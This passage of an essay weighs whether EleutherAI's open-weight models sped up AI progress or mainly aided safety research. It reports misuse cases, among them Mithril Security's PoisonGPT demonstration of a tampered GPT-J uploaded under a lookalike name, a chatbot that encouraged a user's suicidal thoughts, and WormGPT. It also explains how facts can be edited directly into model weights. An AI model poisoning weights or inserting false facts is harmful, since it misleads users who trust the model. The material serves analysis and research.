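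Kilcher also put the model on Hugging Face, where anyone could download it. He argued that he had made a scientific point, since the model did better than less offensive models on a well-known test of truthfulness. Critics replied that he could have made the point without releasing the model. More than 300 people signed a statement by the Stanford researcher Percy Liang condemning the release, and Hugging Face restricted access.

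Kilcher clearly used GPT-J. The writer Kathryn Cramer accused him of choosing it as a workaround because OpenAI would have banned him for trying this with GPT-3. She was probably right about OpenAI, whose rules prohibited harassment. But other models would also have let him avoid those rules. Meta's FairSeq models had been available for six months and the smaller OPT models for one month, and either would probably have learned to imitate the posts just as well. Even GPT-2 might have been good enough to produce short insults on an anonymous board.

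The incident shows the limits of control after a release more clearly than it shows faster diffusion of capabilities. Hugging Face could block new downloads of Kilcher's model, but neither it nor EleutherAI could delete existing copies.

### The death in Belgium

In March 2023, the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man in his thirties had died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with Eliza, a chatbot on Chai's app. He had become very anxious about climate change. The Markup's *In AI We Don't Trust* (2023) reports that, in chat logs La Libre had seen, the chatbot encouraged him when he expressed suicidal thoughts. His widow said he would still be alive without the chatbot.

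These reports are not enough to establish how far the chatbot caused his death. He had been worried about the climate for about two years and had withdrawn from his family. *Chatbot convinces Belgian to commit suicide*, a forum post relaying an account from the newspaper De Standaard, adds that he had a history of psychological difficulties.

The connection with GPT-J is probable but indirect. The Brussels Times' *Belgian man commits suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT* and Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'* both name GPT-J, although the first headline mistakenly refers to ChatGPT. Motherboard, a technology news site, reported only that Chai had fine-tuned an open-source model. Chai's paper from the same month confirms that the company was running a version of GPT-J. None of these sources identifies which version generated the messages to this man.

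Chai could have offered a similar chatbot using FairSeq or, leaving aside its licence, OPT. Its own decisions seem to have mattered more than its choice of model. Chai fine-tuned the chatbot to be captivating and built a system to select the replies most likely to keep people talking, although it is not known whether that system was active in these conversations. When Motherboard tried the app after the death, the chatbot gave dangerous answers about suicide with very little prompting.

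Critics of open release can still point out that no one outside Chai had to approve the product. OpenAI could have rejected such an app or cut it off after the first complaint. EleutherAI had warned against using GPT-J in this way but could not enforce the warning.

### WormGPT and PoisonGPT

WormGPT was a chatbot that its developer advertised on a hacking forum in 2023 as a way to do "all sorts of illegal stuff". Licences cost between €500 and €5,000. The security company SlashNext asked it to write an email that would trick an employee into paying a false invoice, and found the result disturbingly persuasive.

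The developer, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, told Krebs on Security (2023) that the service had used GPT-J from the beginning and had about 200 paying customers. He would not discuss where its models came from. The only direct evidence that the service used GPT-J is therefore the word of a man selling a tool to criminals. He had little reason to invent a connection to a two-year-old model, but he may have left things out.

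He also said that WormGPT was no different from any other uncensored model, or from ChatGPT when a user had tricked it into ignoring its rules. If so, almost everything GPT-J gave his customers was available elsewhere in the summer of 2023. Sophos' *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs*, a survey of four criminal forums and marketplaces, found considerable scepticism about such tools, including accusations that some were scams. Other sellers later adopted the WormGPT name, and CyberScoop's *Uncensored AI tool traced to Mistral, xAI Grok* reports on two versions that used newer models from Mistral and xAI.

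In July 2023, the French security company Mithril Security released a demonstration called PoisonGPT. It altered GPT-J to give a false answer about the first Moon landing but otherwise behave almost normally, then uploaded the model to Hugging Face under EleutherAI's name with a letter missing. The company wanted to show that people who download a model cannot easily tell who made it or whether someone has tampered with it.

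The link to GPT-J is certain, because Mithril Security explained what it had done. Any popular open-weight model would have worked, and the researchers gained nothing from GPT-J being first. The demonstration showed a risk that API customers do not face in the same form. API customers must trust the company that runs the model, whereas people who use open weights may also have to trust a stranger who uploaded a copy.

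### The move to newer models

LLaMA quickly became the usual starting point for hobbyists. Meta intended it for researchers who applied for access, but copies of the weights were circulating online within about a week of its February 2023 release. People who did not need a commercial licence had little reason to stay with GPT-J, which was weaker at a similar size. Pygmalion's volunteers moved to LLaMA that spring.

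Companies took slightly longer because of the licence, and some stayed with EleutherAI for a while. Databricks replaced the original Dolly after 19 days. Willison writes in *Free Dolly* that Dolly 2.0 used a 12-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a newer EleutherAI family. Databricks also avoided Alpaca's licence restrictions by having its employees write 15,000 questions and answers.

*The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open language models, found that Meta's Llama models accounted for 25% of new derived models in November 2023. By February 2026 their share had fallen to 11%, while Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had 69%. Users evidently switch when a better model comes along, so many of GPT-J's early users would probably have adopted FairSeq or OPT if GPT-J had not been available.

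NovelAI instead trained its own model, Clio, which it released on 23 May 2023. It soon listed Krake among its legacy models. Clio had only three billion parameters, but NovelAI trained it on about 1.6 trillion tokens, more than three times as many as EleutherAI had used for GPT-NeoX-20B. By the usual formula, training Clio took about half as much compute as training GPT-NeoX-20B (6 × 3 billion × 1.6 trillion = 2.9 × 10²²). Clio could also consider four times as much of a story when writing the next line.

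NovelAI's history is a small piece of evidence for claim B, that other developers caught up sooner. The company started by fine-tuning other developers' weights, learned the business, found paying customers and within two years had developed its own model, Clio. EleutherAI's and Meta's models probably both helped it do so. But Clio was specialised for writing fiction, and NovelAI released it two months after OpenAI launched GPT-4.

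## What later open models took from EleutherAI

By mid-2023, most developers had stopped building on EleutherAI's weights, but many still used its software or a design it had helped to popularise. Some of its members had also joined other developers, including OpenAI. This matters more for claims B and C than the downloads do, because a company that trains its own models has little use for somebody else's weights but may well copy a better method or hire the person who devised it.

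### Rotary position embeddings

The most widely copied technique in EleutherAI's models is a way of representing word order, which the group adopted but did not invent.

GPT-3 and similar models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and repeatedly updates it with information from other tokens in a step called attention. For each token, the model computes a query vector and a key vector. It then multiplies one token's query by another token's key, number by number, and adds up the results. The higher this total, called the dot product, the more the first token draws on the second.

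The dot product doesn't depend on where the tokens are in the text. To account for position, GPT-3 learns a separate vector for every position and adds it to the token's own vector at the start. This is simple, but the model has to learn about position 10 and position 900 separately, even though the distance between two words is usually what matters.

Rotary position embeddings build that distance into the dot product:

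1. Split each query and key into pairs of numbers, and treat each pair (a, b) as an arrow on a flat surface.
2. Rotate the arrow by an angle that depends on the token's position. For a token at position m, pair number i turns by m × θᵢ, so that (a, b) becomes (a cos mθᵢ − b sin mθᵢ, a sin mθᵢ + b cos mθᵢ).
3. Give each pair its own speed, θᵢ = 10000^(−2i/d), where d is how many numbers are rotated and i counts the pairs from zero.
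4. Take the dot product as before.

The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose a query arrow of length |q| points in direction α, and a key arrow of length |k| points in direction β. If their tokens are at positions m and n, the rotated pair contributes:

|q| × |k| × cos(α − β + (m − n)θ)

Only the difference between the positions is left, so tokens at positions 3 and 5 affect each other exactly as they would at positions 103 and 105.

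The fast-turning pairs separate neighbouring tokens, and the slow ones encode longer distances. Each query in GPT-NeoX-20B has 96 numbers. Black and colleagues rotated only the first 24, because early experiments suggested that this was the best compromise between quality and speed. By the formula, the fastest of the 12 pairs completes a turn about every six tokens and the slowest about every 29,000.

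### From Su's blog posts to 20 billion parameters

Jianlin Su introduced the method in Chinese-language blog posts in early 2021. Su, Lu and colleagues followed that April with a paper, *RoFormer* (2021), which at first had only preliminary results on Chinese text. By October they had added English experiments, run on two servers with four GPUs each. In these, a translation model's score rose from 27.3 to 27.5. On six tests of language understanding, a rotary version of Google's BERT did better than the original on three and worse on three. Su and colleagues said they could not fully explain why their model learned faster.

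EleutherAI's *Rotary Embeddings*, a post from April 2021, explained the method in English, with a derivation and working code. The authors credited Su and wrote that they wanted to bring the idea to the attention of more researchers. They also trained otherwise similar models with different position methods and compared their losses, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better:

| Position method | Loss, about 125 million parameters | Loss, about 1.4 billion parameters |
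|---|---|---|
| Learned positions, as in GPT-3 | 2.809 | 2.240 |
| Relative positions, as in Google's T5 | 2.801 | 2.223 |
| Rotary | 2.759 | 2.173 |

The two columns come from different training text, so results can be compared only within a column. At the larger size, the rotary model learned about 30% faster than the one with learned positions and 10–20% faster than the one with T5's method. The extra calculation slowed training by 1–3%. These larger models were trained on only about eight billion tokens, 2% of the number used for GPT-J-6B, and an early advantage can shrink over a full run.

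EleutherAI then used rotary embeddings in GPT-J-6B and GPT-NeoX-20B. Neither model was a controlled test, because the group did not train a second copy with another position method. But the two models showed that a developer could use rotary embeddings at 6 billion and then 20 billion parameters and get a competitive model. A developer about to spend millions of dollars on a training run would probably find that more reassuring than a score on a translation test.

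### Attention and feed-forward layers in parallel

EleutherAI's members were the source of the other technique. Each layer of a transformer has an attention step and a feed-forward step, which processes every token's vector separately. Leaving out a step that rescales the numbers, a standard layer turns its input x into an output like this:

y = x + Attention(x)

output = y + FeedForward(y)

For GPT-J-6B, Wang and Komatsuzaki gave both steps the same input:

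output = x + Attention(x) + FeedForward(x)

In the parallel design, the feed-forward step can no longer use what attention has just found in the same layer, which might make the model slightly worse, but training is faster. Developers split a large model across several processors, each of which computes part of every layer, and the processors must repeatedly stop to add their partial results together. Nvidia's *Megatron-LM* (2019) describes a method in which this happens four times per layer. Attention and the feed-forward step each require one exchange when the model makes a prediction and another when the computer works out how to adjust the weights. With the parallel design, each processor adds its own two results first, so two exchanges per layer are enough.

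Running the attention and feed-forward steps in parallel, instead of one after the other, let GPT-J's training code process 15% more text per second, according to Black and colleagues, with about the same loss early in training. They used the same design for GPT-NeoX-20B, but mistakenly rescaled the inputs to the two steps separately. They noticed too late to start again, though small experiments suggested that the mistake made no difference.

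### What Google and Meta adopted

Google used both techniques in PaLM, a closed model with 540 billion parameters that it announced in April 2022. Its researchers credited Su and colleagues for rotary embeddings, and Wang and Komatsuzaki for parallel layers. They too found that the parallel design made training about 15% faster. It slightly reduced quality in a model with 8 billion parameters but not in one with 62 billion, so they assumed it would do no harm in the full model. Google's *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022) reported that the same design could also halve part of the communication time when the finished model ran.

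This is the clearest evidence for claim C. PaLM was one of the most capable models of its time, and a method from EleutherAI, a volunteer project, shortened its training. The run lasted about 64 days and would have taken nine or ten days longer without the method. Google's engineers might have found the method themselves, in which case EleutherAI's work saved them less time. They also did not need GPT-J's weights to use it, since it takes only one line of training code.

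Meta's LLaMA uses rotary embeddings but not parallel layers. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues credited Su and colleagues with introducing the embeddings and named "GPTNeo" as the inspiration for using them. That name is slightly wrong, because EleutherAI published GPT-Neo's weights a month before its post on rotary embeddings, and GPT-J-6B was its first released model to use them. But the acknowledgement is explicit, and it matters because so many later developers copied LLaMA.

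Other large models varied:

| Model | Developer | Rotary embeddings | Parallel layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM (April 2022) | Google | Yes | Yes |
| OPT (May 2022) | Meta | No | No |
| BLOOM (July 2022) | BigScience | No | No |
| GLM-130B (August 2022) | Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI | Yes | No |
| LLaMA (February 2023) | Meta | Yes | No |
| Falcon (2023) | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | Yes | Yes |

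Falcon's developers, in *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023), credited Wang and Komatsuzaki with introducing parallel layers and found that using them caused no measurable loss of quality. Rotary embeddings spread much further. *TinyLlama* (2024), a report on a small open model that follows LLaMA's design, lists PaLM, Llama and Alibaba's Qwen among the models that use them. Chen, Yue and colleagues, in *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (2026), call them a core component of modern transformers for language, images and 3D data.

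EleutherAI's role in this spread is harder to determine. EleutherAI noted in its own post that the method already had a wide following in some Chinese research circles, and developers in Beijing or Hangzhou could read Su's explanations in the original Chinese. Meta's researchers could have picked the method up from PaLM, which came out ten months before LLaMA. They also had alternatives. BigScience's researchers tested rotary embeddings for BLOOM and preferred ALiBi, which reduces the attention between tokens according to how far apart they are. EleutherAI probably brought forward the use of rotary embeddings in English-speaking laboratories by some months, but each model benefited only slightly because the alternatives were nearly as good.

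EleutherAI also came close to a more valuable discovery, the benefit of training smaller models on more text. It had planned to stop training GPT-NeoX-20B after about 300 billion tokens, the amount OpenAI used for GPT-3, but continued because the model was still improving. In a later history, EleutherAI described this as the first hint of the finding, which DeepMind published soon afterwards. EleutherAI had seen the effect in only one model and did not recognise the general rule, so other developers learned it from DeepMind.

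Much of LLaMA's advantage came from training on more text. Touvron and colleagues trained on up to 1.4 trillion tokens and reported that their 13-billion-parameter model beat the full GPT-3 on most tests. In their comparison on the multiple-choice exams, with five examples in the prompt, GPT-NeoX-20B scored 33.6%, the smallest LLaMA 35.1% and GPT-3 43.9%. The smallest LLaMA had a third as many parameters as GPT-NeoX-20B and, by the usual formula, took about 30% less compute to train.

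### Software for training and testing

Later developers also used the code EleutherAI used to train GPT-NeoX-20B. That code extends Nvidia's Megatron and Microsoft's DeepSpeed. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used it in 2022 to train PolyCoder, a small model for writing programs. Together used it for its RedPajama-INCITE models in 2023, and Stability AI used it for some of its StableLM models. EleutherAI used the code to train its own Pythia models and still maintains it.

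None of these models was near the frontier. They came from universities, start-ups and EleutherAI itself, which fits Cottier's finding that published training code mostly helps developers who are behind. Without GPT-NeoX, its users could have started from Megatron and DeepSpeed instead, but it would have taken them some frustrating weeks of extra work.

Later models more widely reused a smaller part of the project, its tokenizer, which is the program that cuts text into tokens. Black and colleagues built a new one from the Pile and included single tokens for runs of up to 24 spaces. Programmers indent code with spaces, so the new tokenizer could represent a program in fewer tokens than GPT-2's. MosaicML used it for MPT-7B, which soon competed with GPT-J-6B for commercial users.

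EleutherAI's evaluation harness has probably had more users than its training code. The harness runs the same standard tests on different models, including those available only through an API. BigScience used it to test BLOOM, TinyLlama's developers used it to test their model, and Hugging Face used it to run its public leaderboard of open models. EleutherAI now calls it the standard tool for measuring open models.

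Such a tool is useful because small differences in testing can change a score greatly. On the multiple-choice exams, researchers usually check which letter, from A to D, the model considers most likely. EleutherAI found that checking the likelihood of the full answer instead could raise scores by about as much as increasing a model from 6.7 billion to 175 billion parameters. A software bug also affected the group's own results. Its announcement of GPT-NeoX-20B put the model slightly behind FairSeq 13B on language tests, which EleutherAI later traced to a bug in the code that joined the pieces of the model together. The GPT-NeoX-20B paper used the unaffected version.

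A shared set of tests may help developers improve their models faster, because they can see which changes work. It also helps anyone check a developer's claims. Both effects are hard to measure in months, and other groups were building test suites at the same time.

### Members who joined other projects

EleutherAI lost many of its leading members in the months after it released GPT-NeoX-20B. Ben Wang, who had written GPT-J's code, joined OpenAI to work on language models, and Leo Gao went there to study alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers intend. Leahy and Black had already founded Conjecture, an alignment company in London, with Gabriel Alfour. EleutherAI recalled that it was very hard to keep unpaid contributors while teaching them skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

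Wang's move to a closed laboratory may matter as much for claim C as anything EleutherAI published. The laboratory gained an engineer who had trained a six-billion-parameter model with very little help. He might have ended up there anyway, but GPT-J-6B was unusually strong evidence of his ability to show an employer.

EleutherAI was less closely connected with BLOOM than the names they have in common suggest. According to EleutherAI's history, Biderman and another member became heavily involved in BigScience in mid-2022. If that is right, others had already made most of the decisions about BLOOM, which BigScience released in July. EleutherAI also benefited from BigScience, where Biderman met several researchers who later became important contributors to EleutherAI.

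### The charge about Stability AI

In 2023, critics from the AI safety community argued that EleutherAI had been pivotal in creating Stability AI, and so had added another ambitious company to the AI race. Stability's founder, Emad Mostaque, had been active on EleutherAI's Discord server and, according to the critics, recruited much of his first team there. The company raised about $100 million. Mostaque said in February 2023 that EleutherAI had "basically split into two", with the people working on capabilities going to Stability and those working on alignment going to Conjecture.

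EleutherAI does not dispute the hiring, but its account is more complicated. Stability "scooped up" most of the members who had worked on text-to-image generation, and that research gradually left the server. Activity fell so low in the spring of 2022 that members sometimes wondered whether the group was finished. EleutherAI says Stability then gave critical support for the group's revival as a research institute.

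Those members did not gain their skills by copying GPT-3. On 19 July 2021, OpenAI published a model that could generate pictures of only a fixed set of objects and animals. EleutherAI says OpenAI thought the model was safe because of this limit. Six days later, a member known as RiversHaveWings combined it with CLIP, another model OpenAI had released, which measures how well a picture matches a caption. The combined system repeatedly adjusted a picture to improve the match, which let it draw more or less anything a user described. It was worse than OpenAI's own image generator, DALL-E, but needed no expensive training.

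The charge is therefore mostly about the community that formed around the language models, since nobody could have made Stable Diffusion from GPT-J's weights. It is still relevant to the closed laboratories' lead, because Stability was the competitor Sam Altman named in October 2022 when he wanted OpenAI to release an open model quickly. If Stability put pressure on OpenAI, EleutherAI had a part in it. The size of that part is uncertain, because academic researchers in Munich had developed the method behind Stable Diffusion, and Mostaque had the money to hire image researchers from elsewhere.

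Conjecture answered the critics on Leahy's behalf, arguing that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were trying to build superintelligence because they wanted to, not because competitors or investors forced them, and that anyone worried about a race should oppose those companies. The critics themselves had written that Conjecture contributed far less to the race than OpenAI or Anthropic did. But even if the largest companies would have raced anyway, another well-funded competitor could have made them go faster.

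### Open models as a standard part

Some critics argue more generally that an open model can advance the field without being the best, because once a component is free and widely used, it becomes a standard part and many people improve things built on top of it. Stable Diffusion was less capable than the leading image generators, yet its users soon found ways to control the pose of a figure, keep a character consistent between pictures and merge several fine-tuned models into one.

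The usual objection is that for language models these improvements were either small or did not require access to the weights. On this view, merging models has added almost nothing to what the best ones can do. Software that lets a model use tools or work through a long task has mattered more, but people could have developed it just as well through an API.

The history of rotary embeddings partly supports both sides. Developers train a model on passages up to a fixed length, and it usually does badly on longer ones. In 2023 the hobbyist kaiokendev and a team of researchers found that a small change to the rotary formula could raise this limit. If the new maximum is s times the old one, the model uses m/s in place of the position m. With s = 4, a token at position 8,000 gets the rotation that the model learned for position 2,000. A modest amount of fine-tuning then adapts the model to the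 narrower spacing between positions.

This squeezes all the pairs equally and blurs the distinction between neighbouring tokens. A Reddit user proposed slowing the fast-turning pairs less than the slow ones, and someone else posted a further correction on GitHub. A group that included an EleutherAI researcher combined these ideas in a method called YaRN. EleutherAI reported using it to extend the open-weight model Mistral-7B to about 128,000 tokens.

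Nobody could have done this through an ordinary API, because the formula is inside the model, so the objection is wrong about this case. But in May 2023, before the hobbyists began, Anthropic was already selling access to a model that could read 100,000 tokens. The hobbyists' work helped open models catch up, which is claim B, but did little to advance the frontier. It also started from Meta's LLaMA weights. EleutherAI contributed by helping to make rotary embeddings common enough that a trick for one model worked on many.

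### How far open-weight models trail now

Open-weight models have come much closer to the frontier since EleutherAI's releases. The public waited more than two years after the GPT-3 paper for a model of similar quality that anyone could download. In November 2024, Cottier and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months on an index that combines many tests.

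In January 2026, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Most of the leading Chinese models have open weights, so this is nearly the same gap that the earlier estimate put at three months, and the difference shows how much the result depends on the method. Both figures compare models that outsiders can test. Closed laboratories also have stronger unreleased models, so open models are further behind the true frontier than either figure suggests.

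Large companies, which had the processors that EleutherAI lacked, narrowed the gap. Meta led at first with its Llama models, then Chinese developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI overtook it. By the end of 2022, EleutherAI counted GPT-NeoX-20B as tied with two other models for sixth-largest among those freely available, and decided that the world no longer needed EleutherAI to train large models.

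Little in today's leading open models can be traced to EleutherAI's 2021 and 2022 releases. Rotary embeddings are the main exception, but the Chinese developers got those from Su. Meta's borrowing is better documented, but it was limited to one component of LLaMA and some text from the Pile, which several other developers also used.

EleutherAI may have had more influence on the decision to publish weights. It had released three models without any obvious disaster by the time Meta offered the largest OPT model to researchers, which may have made it easier for people inside Meta to argue for openness. But the OPT paper mentions EleutherAI only in a footnote, and Meta had published the FairSeq models before GPT-NeoX-20B came out. EleutherAI's influence on these decisions remains a guess without an account from the people who made them.

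## Whether the models mainly served safety research

EleutherAI's defenders argue that the open weights mattered mainly because they gave safety researchers a model to study. For that to be right, four things must be true:

- Some safety research requires the weights of large language models.
- Researchers outside the leading companies could not get suitable weights anywhere else.
- Those researchers did use EleutherAI's models.
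- Safety research was the main thing the releases made possible.

Researchers used the models, and those studying how training text affects a model's behaviour had no good substitute. Much of the other research could have used GPT-2, OpenAI's API or Meta's models instead. The claim that the models mainly served safety research is the weakest, because far more people used them for entertainment than for research.

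### What an API leaves out

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. They record the numbers it computes at each layer, change some of them partway through, and see how this affects the prediction. OpenAI's API did not allow this because it returned only text and the probabilities of likely tokens.

EleutherAI's members agreed that an API was enough for some alignment research. But they pointed out that interpretability needs the weights, and that many methods for making a model more controllable or robust involve training it further. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a statement to the US Senate, Biderman complained that companies regularly suspended the accounts of researchers who tested their models' limits.

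To find out whether a model composed a paragraph about a court case or copied it, a researcher needs the training text, because the weights alone do not show what text the model was trained on. EleutherAI published the Pile, so anyone could check, but OpenAI did not publish the text it used for GPT-2 or GPT-3.

Partly trained copies of a model, known as checkpoints, let researchers see when during training it develops an ability or an unwanted behavior. Black and colleagues released about 150 of them for GPT-NeoX-20B, while OpenAI's customers could use only finished models.

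### What researchers already had

GPT-2's weights, public since 2019, were enough for a good deal of interpretability research. In 2020, before EleutherAI had published any model, the blogger nostalgebraist used GPT-2 to show how a model's prediction of the next token changes from layer to layer.

Leahy recalled in the 2022 interview that people in AI safety had asked why he didn't just use GPT-2 and challenged him to name three experiments that needed a larger model. He said he could have named three, but that the challenge missed the point, which was to look very hard at a large model and see what turned up. EleutherAI's more specific reason was that some abilities appear only in larger models. GPT-2, for example, showed only the beginnings of few-shot learning.

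These were the main options for a researcher who worked in English:

| Model | Largest size | Can outsiders inspect and alter it? | Is the training text public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, through the API | 175 billion | No | No |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | Yes | No |
| T5 (Google) | 11 billion | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-Neo and GPT-J-6B | 6 billion | Yes | Yes |
| FairSeq (Meta, from December 2021) | 13 billion | Yes | No |

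T5 looks like a good alternative, but it works differently from GPT-3, so findings about it may not hold for GPT-style models.

The claim that outsiders had no other source is therefore true only of GPT-style models that were larger than GPT-2 and had training text anyone could search. Researchers who needed only the weights of such a model had another source once Meta published the FairSeq models.

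### Truthfulness

In the GPT-NeoX-20B paper, Black and colleagues listed seven works that earlier open models had made possible. The list is weaker evidence for EleutherAI than it looks, because one item is nostalgebraist's post about OpenAI's GPT-2 and another is about collections of images and text. But three others are substantial studies that used EleutherAI's models, and the paper cites a fourth, on arithmetic, elsewhere.

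*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested whether language models repeat popular misconceptions. The researchers wrote 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories, put them to GPT-3, GPT-2, EleutherAI's models and a version of T5, and judged by hand whether each answer was true. GPT-3 answered truthfully 58% of the time with the best prompt they tried, compared with 94% for a person.

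Larger models were generally less truthful. GPT-J-6B was 17% less truthful than the smallest GPT-Neo model. When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version gave a true but unhelpful answer about reflections, and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. They attributed this to larger models being better at imitating what people write, including the mistakes.

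The trend might also have come from questions that exploited some quirk of GPT-3, because Lin and colleagues had tried out many of the questions on that model and dropped those it consistently got right. EleutherAI's models were trained on different text and showed the same trend, which makes this explanation less likely.

That was a useful check, but it did not need GPT-J's weights, because the researchers only read the models' answers. The comparison also included GPT-2. The researchers fine-tuned a version of GPT-3 to judge answers automatically, and its ratings matched those of human judges 90–96% of the time on models not used in its training. One of the three authors, Jacob Hilton, worked at OpenAI. The study would almost certainly have gone ahead without EleutherAI.

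### Locating and editing facts

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, did need weights. They wanted to find out where a model stores a fact, such as the location of Seattle's Space Needle, and used a method with three runs:

1. Give the model the words "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record its internal numbers as it predicts "Seattle".
2. Run it again, adding random noise to the numbers for "The Space Needle", so that it usually loses the answer.
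3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the original numbers for one token at one layer. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that spot helps the model recall the fact.

They did this for 1,000 facts in the largest version of GPT-2. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single hidden state in the fifteenth layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of that effect came from the feed-forward steps in the middle layers.

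Meng and colleagues then tried to change facts there. They treated one of the tables of weights in a feed-forward step, W, as a kind of dictionary. Multiplying W by a list of numbers that stands for a subject, the key k, gives another list that stands for what the model knows about it, the value v. To attach a new value v* to the key k*, they changed the weights like this:

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

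Multiplying the new table by k* gives exactly v*. C summarizes the keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, and including it minimizes the disturbance to other facts.

To test the method, the researchers inserted false statements into each model and scored the results out of 100. The score measured how often the model rated the new statement more probable than the original, how often it still did so after they reworded the prompt, and how often its facts about similar subjects stayed intact. GPT-2 scored 89.2 over 7,500 edits, against 66.9 with the best competing method. GPT-J-6B scored 91.5 over 2,000 edits, against 68.7.

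The test on GPT-J showed that the method also worked on a model four times the size of GPT-2, which matters to anyone who hopes to apply it to the most capable models. But Meng and colleagues had done most of the analysis on GPT-2 and could have published it without GPT-J. The FairSeq models came out two months before the paper, so the researchers might also have repeated the test on one of them after a short delay.

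"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT", by Meng and colleagues, is the study that both sides mention most. Leahy cited it when explaining why releasing GPT-J had probably been right, and critics of EleutherAI accepted it as valuable safety research. An AI alignment grant from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, helped pay for it. Meng and colleagues also warned that people could use direct editing to add misinformation to a model, as Mithril Security later demonstrated with PoisonGPT.

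### Memorisation

Language models can repeat parts of their training text word for word, including private information. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, measured how often EleutherAI's models did this. They took roughly 500,000 passages from the Pile, gave a model all but the last 50 tokens of each, and counted a passage as memorised if the model produced those 50 tokens exactly.

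Larger models memorised more of their training data. Each tenfold increase in size, from 125 million parameters up to GPT-J's six billion, raised the share of passages a model completed by about 19 percentage points. Longer prompts also raised that share. GPT-J completed 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450.

A model might complete a passage it hasn't memorized because the ending is easy to guess, so Carlini and colleagues gave the same passages to GPT-2, which was trained on different text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%.

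The sample deliberately contained many passages that appear repeatedly in the Pile, so these percentages are much higher than for typical text. From a random sample, the researchers estimated that GPT-J had memorised at least 1% of the Pile. Earlier work on GPT-2 had found only about 600 memorised examples, or 0.00000015% of its training text. The figures differ largely because researchers had GPT-J's training text and could prompt the model with real passages instead of waiting for it to produce one.

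Carlini and colleagues' tests of OPT show how much their research on memorisation depended on access to the training data. Meta had trained OPT on a modified and deduplicated version of the Pile. Even the 66-billion-parameter OPT model reproduced less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model. Without Meta's version, the researchers could not tell whether Meta's careful preparation of the text had reduced memorisation or whether OPT had memorised other text.

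The study supports the defenders better than the work on truthfulness or editing does, with two reservations. Most of the researchers worked at Google, so they were hardly outsiders. They also repeated parts of the study on T5 and on three of Google's own GPT-style models, so they could have run a smaller version without EleutherAI, though they would have learned less from it. T5's three-billion-parameter version memorised 3.5% of passages that appeared 100 times in its training text, against 53.6% for the larger GPT-Neo model, so results from T5 alone would have made memorisation look like a minor problem.

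The other reservation is that Carlini and colleagues left out GPT-NeoX-20B because EleutherAI had trained it with a different setup and tokenizer, which made a fair comparison difficult. The smaller models were therefore more useful for their study than the largest one.

### Arithmetic and the training text

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, asked whether models that get sums right have learned arithmetic. They gave GPT-J and two GPT-Neo models thousands of simple problems and counted how often each number appears in the Pile. For each kind of problem they calculated a performance gap:

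gap = accuracy on the most frequent 10% of numbers − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 36% of multiplications right, and the gap was 78 percentage points. For addition, it got 88% right, and the gap was 17 points. In one comparison, GPT-J was over 20 points more accurate when multiplying by 24 than by 23. Someone who knows how to multiply should be about equally accurate with both.

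These figures do not prove that the model was repeating sums it had seen. Some of the gap could arise because round numbers, which are common in ordinary text, are also easy to multiply. But the result is a good reason to distrust a model's test scores until somebody has checked its training text.

Razeghi and colleagues did not use GPT-2, and they could not have done the same study on GPT-3 or FairSeq because the developers of those models had not published the training text. Of the four studies, theirs depended most on EleutherAI. It is also the least obviously about safety, since it concerns how to interpret test results, although finding out what a model can really do requires reliable tests.

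### Weights, data and size

Defenders of EleutherAI's releases cannot easily argue both that other models were about to make them redundant and that researchers could not have done without them. If the FairSeq models mean that GPT-J brought public access forward by at most six months, then researchers who needed only the weights also got them at most six months earlier.

The Pile, EleutherAI's training dataset, was harder to replace than its models. Meta published FairSeq's weights without the training text, so Razeghi and colleagues would have waited longer for a substitute dataset. The safety argument is therefore strongest for publishing a range of models with their training data, and much weaker for publishing the largest model EleutherAI could train.

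Some researchers prefer small models. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024) studied where a model stores the passages it has memorised, using a GPT-Neo model with only 125 million parameters. This model was easier to inspect than the larger ones and had still memorised plenty of text. It is about the size of the smallest GPT-2, so publishing it gave hardly anyone a new capability. Carlini and colleagues, however, needed larger models because they were measuring the effect of model size.

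EleutherAI could not have known in advance which model sizes would be most useful. GPT-NeoX-20B came out in the same month as three of the four studies, so they provide little evidence of its own contribution.

### Pythia and later research models

EleutherAI's first three releases were awkward for comparing models of different sizes. The group had trained GPT-J-6B and GPT-NeoX-20B with different software, tokenizers and amounts of text, so if one behaved better than the other, a researcher could not be sure that size was the reason.

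In 2023 EleutherAI published Pythia, a family of models designed for this kind of comparison. They range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were all trained on the same text in the same order. EleutherAI also published checkpoints, so researchers can follow a model's development during training as well as compare sizes. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024), another study of memorisation, used Pythia because the fixed order let the researchers attribute differences between the models to their size.

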